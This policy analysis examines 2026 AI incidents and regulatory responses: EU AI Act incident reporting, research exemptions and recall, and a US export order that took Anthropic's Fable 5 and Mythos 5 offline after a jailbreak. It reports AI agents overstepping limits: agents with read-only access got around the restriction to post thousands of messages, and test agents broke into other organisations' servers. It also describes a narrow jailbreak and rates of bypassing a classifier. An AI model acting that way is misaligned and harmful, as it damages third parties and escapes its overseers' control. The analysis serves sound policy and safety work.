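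The Medicare breach involved two delays, one before OpenAI discovered it and one before OpenAI reported it. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. Since the government heard in September, OpenAI probably discovered the breach in August, about two months after it happened. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the delay in reporting. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The Code's system of a brief first report followed by updates is designed to prevent this kind of wait.

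Australia might not have received a warning even if the provider had fully complied with EU law. Reports under Article 55 go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. The article does not require a provider to tell the organisation whose computers its agent entered. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement, but this is a slow way to warn an organisation about a vulnerability in its own website. The provider should have to tell the victim directly, because the victim is usually the one who can fix the vulnerability.

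The wiki incident is harder to judge because the public accounts conflict. The agents were only allowed to read the site, but they got around the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to exchange tips about their task. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face, or Euractiv may not have counted a report that arrived late. Cornelißen writes that Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, and without the date outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty.

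Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident on 11 September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly, since the only incident it clearly reported was the most serious one then known. The company has since adopted an internal procedure meant to speed up reporting.

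Anthropic and Google had similar incidents. During tests, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

### Did Article 55 cover these incidents?

OpenAI could argue that even the Hugging Face breach was not a "serious incident", because it killed or injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta consider that position arguable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the breach, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Much depends on whether stolen passwords and days of repair work count as serious harm to property.

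The Act's research exemption is a bigger obstacle. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty because it came from an internal test of an unreleased model. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe.

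This reply is strong, because the exemption can hardly cover a model that customers were already using. But OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, so the product it tested was not quite the one it sold. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit it well.

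Exempting research makes sense while a failure stays inside the laboratory, but much less sense once an agent has broken into another company's servers. Companies test the most dangerous abilities before release, often with the fewest safeguards, so a duty that begins at release misses many of the incidents a regulator most needs to know about. Küsters wants the Commission to use the Code or guidance to clarify how providers should report incidents from such tests. This would help with willing companies, but guidance cannot override an exemption in the Act.

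Lawmakers could instead require a brief report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission. Arnold and Llerena criticise similar US laws for making the duty to report depend on facts that often emerge only after someone has reported and investigated the incident. This rule would avoid that problem. It would produce some reports about trivial events, but a short notice takes little effort to write, and the AI Office could ask for more detail only when it needed it.

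EU data protection law already has a broader rule for breaches of personal data. HSF Kramer explains that an organisation must report such a breach even if no human carried out the attack. The usual deadline is 72 hours. But the organisation that controls the data must notify the regulator, and in these cases that is normally the victim. The duty does not apply if the agents reached no personal data.

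### From information requests to talk of a recall

On 11 September, the day of the RubyGems revelations, Regnier told reporters that the AI Act was no longer just "rules on paper". According to AFP, as quoted by Cornelißen, Regnier added that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Regnier did not say the Commission was considering a recall of any particular model, but Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility in connection with actual incidents.

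The Commission's next steps were milder. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, said the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Office asked, among other things, whether providers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

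In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not have to prove that the breaches were serious incidents, but it would still have to show that the research exemption did not apply.

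It would be normal for the Commission to open a formal investigation four or five months after gaining new powers. Christoph recalls that it opened proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms. None of its early cases under those powers led to a fine in the first year.

A recall would have been a poor remedy for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had not put the more powerful model on the market, so the Commission could not have recalled it, and the company could have kept testing it in the United States. The Commission could have recalled GPT-5.6 Sol, but European businesses would have lost a product because of a badly isolated test. A binding commitment to isolate tests properly and monitor them in real time would address the fault. A recall makes more sense when the danger comes from customers using the model.

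The threat of a recall may still be useful, since a company that fears losing the European market has an incentive to offer good commitments. It also gives deployers a reason to prepare. Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but advises developers to build their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting.

### Models released before August 2025

Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The extra time also applies to Article 55, so providers may not yet be legally required to report an incident involving one of these models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to record their reasons.

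Providers will seldom have to retrain a model to comply. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the provider of an older model does not have to retrain it or make it unlearn data if the provider cannot undo what it did in the past, if some information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must explain the situation in its copyright policy and training-data summary. For example, a company that cannot reconstruct which websites it copied in 2023 can disclose this instead of retraining the model.

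This is a reasonable compromise for paperwork about the past, because retraining a large model is expensive. The guidelines offer this relief only for past training, so a provider must still deal with present dangers under its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

Providers also get at most two extra years, while the exemption for older hiring tools has no end date for private companies. Some models will never have to comply, because their providers will retire them first. OpenAI, for example, plans to remove GPT-4o from its API in January 2027, more than six months before the deadline.

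### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

The Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, but Article 93 also uses the word for models without explaining it. The meaning is clear enough for a hosted model, since the provider can stop answering requests from the EU. Downloaded copies would keep working, as DeepSeek's did in Italy.

A recall order could still require the provider to take down its own files and warn users, which would slow the spread of new copies. Authorities would have to deal with other companies to reach existing copies.

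Regulators could begin with hosts, meaning the sites that store model files and the cloud companies that run models for customers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site that learns it is storing illegal content must remove it promptly or risk liability. The law defines illegal content broadly enough that a recalled model arguably qualifies. A host can take down its own copy within hours, though someone may upload the same files elsewhere under another name.

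National authorities could also act against products built on the model. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). If a company's customer-service chatbot endangers people because of the model inside it, the authority can order the company to correct or withdraw the chatbot. The authority must handle each product separately, and must first find out which model it uses. These powers do not cover people who run a copy of the model at home for private purposes.

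People who modify a downloaded model are also hard to regulate. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes another company's model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of that. Someone who makes a model more dangerous may therefore have none of a provider's duties, and the original provider cannot control the new version.

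The effectiveness of these measures depends on the danger. Suppose people have downloaded 200,000 copies of a model, but ten hosting companies handle 90% of its use. If the model gives bad medical advice, action against those ten companies could prevent about 90% of the harm. If the model is good at breaking into computer networks, the same action might prevent very little, because criminals would keep their own copies and need only one for an attack.

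The Commission therefore has to act on a dangerous downloadable model before the files go online. Companies that signed the Code have promised to give the AI Office a safety report on an advanced model by the time they release it. This is soon enough for a hosted model, which the provider can still switch off. If a provider plans to publish the parameters, the AI Office should get the report several weeks earlier, while it can still ask the provider to wait.

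## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

The US government has already forced two AI models offline, while the European Commission has only raised the possibility of recalling one. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

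Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are versions of the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company supplied it only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards against misuse.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
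| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reaches Anthropic at 5.21 p.m., and users lose access by about 10 p.m. |
| 26 June | Lutnick clears Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
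| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned the problem on a call about something else, and that White House officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' most advanced models.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Either way, the order came about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent.

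### An export control as an off switch

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and that the Commerce Department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader. Anthropic needed a licence to supply either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

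Under the "deemed export" rule, US export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a French engineer visiting San Francisco as well as to a bank in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not apply to lawful permanent residents.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the United States. If Fable 5 had 50 million foreign users, an identity check that caught 99% of them would still let 500,000 through. Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties, so Anthropic had good reason not to rely on either method.

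The government may have wanted to block everyone, Americans included. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech and former White House adviser, called that the real goal in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* says the focus on foreigners was probably a side effect of the only legal tool immediately available. Both readings can be true, because the government had no quick, established way to suspend a model for safety reasons and used a power over exports instead.

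That power may not extend that far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. A risk involving those countries does not obviously justify cutting off access for Canadians.

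It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the model's parameters never leave the provider's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

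The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though engineers can work backwards from a compiled program to something like its source code.

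No court has settled whether the order was legal, so the government can try to issue a similar one. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal", S&P Global (2026) reported.

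### The flaw and the new filter

Amazon's researchers had found a way to word requests that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic classed this jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards) as narrow, meaning that it unlocks only one kind of behaviour. The company said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which would unlock a wide range of behaviours.

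Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic did not withdraw the model or announce any retraining. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 users get a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%. The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance would be about 10%.

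These calculations probably overstate the danger. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse, and it says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic has not said how many more. If programmers sent 10 million harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.5% of them, 50,000 more requests a day would go to the older model. An answer from the older model is better than a refusal, but the switch still hurts people who defend computer systems, because their legitimate work looks most like an attack. Some of them had complained before the change that Fable 5 blocked too much.

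The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong", but the company's summary includes no test results. If the summary is accurate, the department shut down a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated highly, though they may have reached that view only after the order.

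In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick relied on promises about Anthropic's conduct as well as on the repair. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change. Anthropic had to negotiate its conditions in private, and other developers still don't know what standard it met, whereas in 2023 the Italian authority publicly told OpenAI what it had to do to get ChatGPT back.

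### Did the flaw justify the order?

The government claimed that the jailbreak was dangerous. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examined Amazon's findings and concluded that users could remove the safeguards. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

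Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and found the government's response "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, but her reading matches other public descriptions of what the researchers obtained.

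Anthropic also found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. All eight models it tested could reproduce the code that exploited one of the flaws, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are strong evidence that the specific results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new.

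An administration official gave Axios a different reason for leaving other models alone, saying that none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official compared what the models could do without safeguards, while Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced. Both could be right, because a weaker model's success at an easy task does not show that Fable 5 would have refused a hard one.

To settle this, testers would have to use Amazon's technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 could perform. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither it nor the government has publicly described such a test. The government wanted to shut down a product, so it should have had to produce that evidence.

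The two sides also disagreed about how to respond to a narrow flaw. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for now, so suspending models over narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases. R Street Institute's *The Fable fiasco* similarly argues that software always has flaws that need patching. But according to Sacks, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a prompt fix or a pause would have prevented the affair.

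If Anthropic did refuse to do anything, the government had a fair reason to compel it to act. But 90 minutes is not enough time to train and test a classifier, so withdrawal was the only way to comply in time. A restriction would have been a better first step. Anthropic could have sent every request related to computer security to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready, and most people would have kept using Fable 5 for everything else.

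The flaw is an even weaker reason for suspending Mythos 5. Anthropic had given that version fewer safeguards and relied on choosing its users carefully, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards did not make Mythos 5 more dangerous. Lutnick seems to have partly accepted this, since he cleared Mythos 5 for approved organisations first.

Distrust of Anthropic's choice of partners would explain the order better. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Tom's Hardware relays another report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the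 jailbreak.

If foreign access was the main worry, the government should have said so, because a new filter on Fable 5 did not limit that access. The government's vague reasons also encouraged suspicion that the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had already led the president to order agencies to stop using the company's products. Sacks denied any connection. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by citing the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

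Those who disagreed about whether the jailbreak was serious had no agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic is now drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most serious jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It has not said what score would lead it to suspend a model.

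### What customers lost and how to prepare

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on it. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion claimed each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. Legion was trying to win a lawsuit, and no court tested its claim. An order issued a year after release would have disrupted far more companies, including many that had dropped their older tools.

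The models were harder to replace for security teams. Scientific American reports that Mozilla had used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in one release of its Firefox browser. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Swire added that weaker defences at European banks would also endanger the United States, because attackers can enter American systems through partners abroad.

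The order may also have made American models look unreliable. Five Democratic senators complained in August that customers might turn to Chinese models, and pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A share price is poor evidence of what customers did, but companies outside the United States do have an incentive to switch, because Washington could cut off their American supplier in an evening.

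Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could switch to Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to find every place where their software calls an affected model, including vendors' products that call it in the background and settings that automatically adopt a provider's newest model. Companies should also record when they stopped using the model and what they used instead. A substitute may need approval under customer contracts or data rules, and that approval is much easier to arrange before an emergency.

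The law firm also suggests that companies find out which staff with access are foreign nationals. That would help if a later order let Americans keep using a model, though companies would have to collect the information without breaking privacy or employment law.

A second model from the same provider is enough if a government suspends one model, but not if it acts against the whole company. For critical work, a deployer should have a backup from another provider, preferably in another country, or a downloaded model. A downloaded model may be less capable, but no provider can switch it off. The deployer should test the backup on a fixed set of past cases several times a year, and decide in advance which tasks people will take over if it makes too many mistakes.

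Whether a tested fallback is worth paying for depends on what an outage would cost. Suppose a company estimates a 5% chance each year of losing its model for 19 days, and would lose $20,000 a day without a substitute. The expected loss is 0.05 × 19 × $20,000, or $19,000 a year. A fallback that prevents most of this loss is worthwhile at $10,000 a year. A company that uses the model only to polish emails can wait for it to come back online.

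### What a law would change

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews, which let developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and had met no objection. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the reviews can be if the alternative is an export control. OpenAI seems to have concluded that they were not truly voluntary. On 26 June, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

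State laws would not have dealt with the problem either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents to the state within 72 hours.

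Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves actual injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A jailbreak that researchers found before it harmed anyone would probably not count, so Anthropic would not have had to report Amazon's finding. Laws like SB 53 help states learn about incidents and penalise developers that hide them, but they do not set up a procedure for ordering a model offline.

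Representative Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill came out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares a revised version of the FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table adds a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately until Politico published it in October (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). As of early December, none of the four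 bills was law.

| Proposal | Main provisions on dangerous models |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, a power to block models, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
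| Anthropic's draft | The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, might not have prevented the June crisis. Anthropic worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak after it. A regulator could have approved the model in good faith and still had to decide three days later whether to take it offline. Any licensing law therefore also needs rules for suspending a model after release.

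The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might have helped most, because they would already have been inside Anthropic and could have tried Amazon's technique on harder tasks within hours. But most of that proposal's measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would give the government a clearer legal power than export control, but without binding standards, developers might still have trouble predicting when the government would use it.

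Anthropic's draft would give companies the most protection. The government would almost certainly have lost under it in June, because it would have had to prove an imminent catastrophe from a report about minor flaws. That might have been the right result, but the test is too strict for a warning that is credible but unconfirmed. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had an interest in making models hard to block, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the order.

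The five senators asked the administration how a company would get notice, present technical evidence and appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. A good law would settle these questions. In June, a bipartisan group of House members had asked whether the government had tested all models against the same standard (Representative Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

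A fair procedure can be fast. Congress could let officials suspend a model for a few days if they give written reasons, then require them to convince an independent reviewer before extending the suspension. The reviewer could order a restriction instead if that would deal with the danger. Under this procedure, Anthropic could have presented its comparison with other models in the first week after the June order, and the government would have had to answer it.
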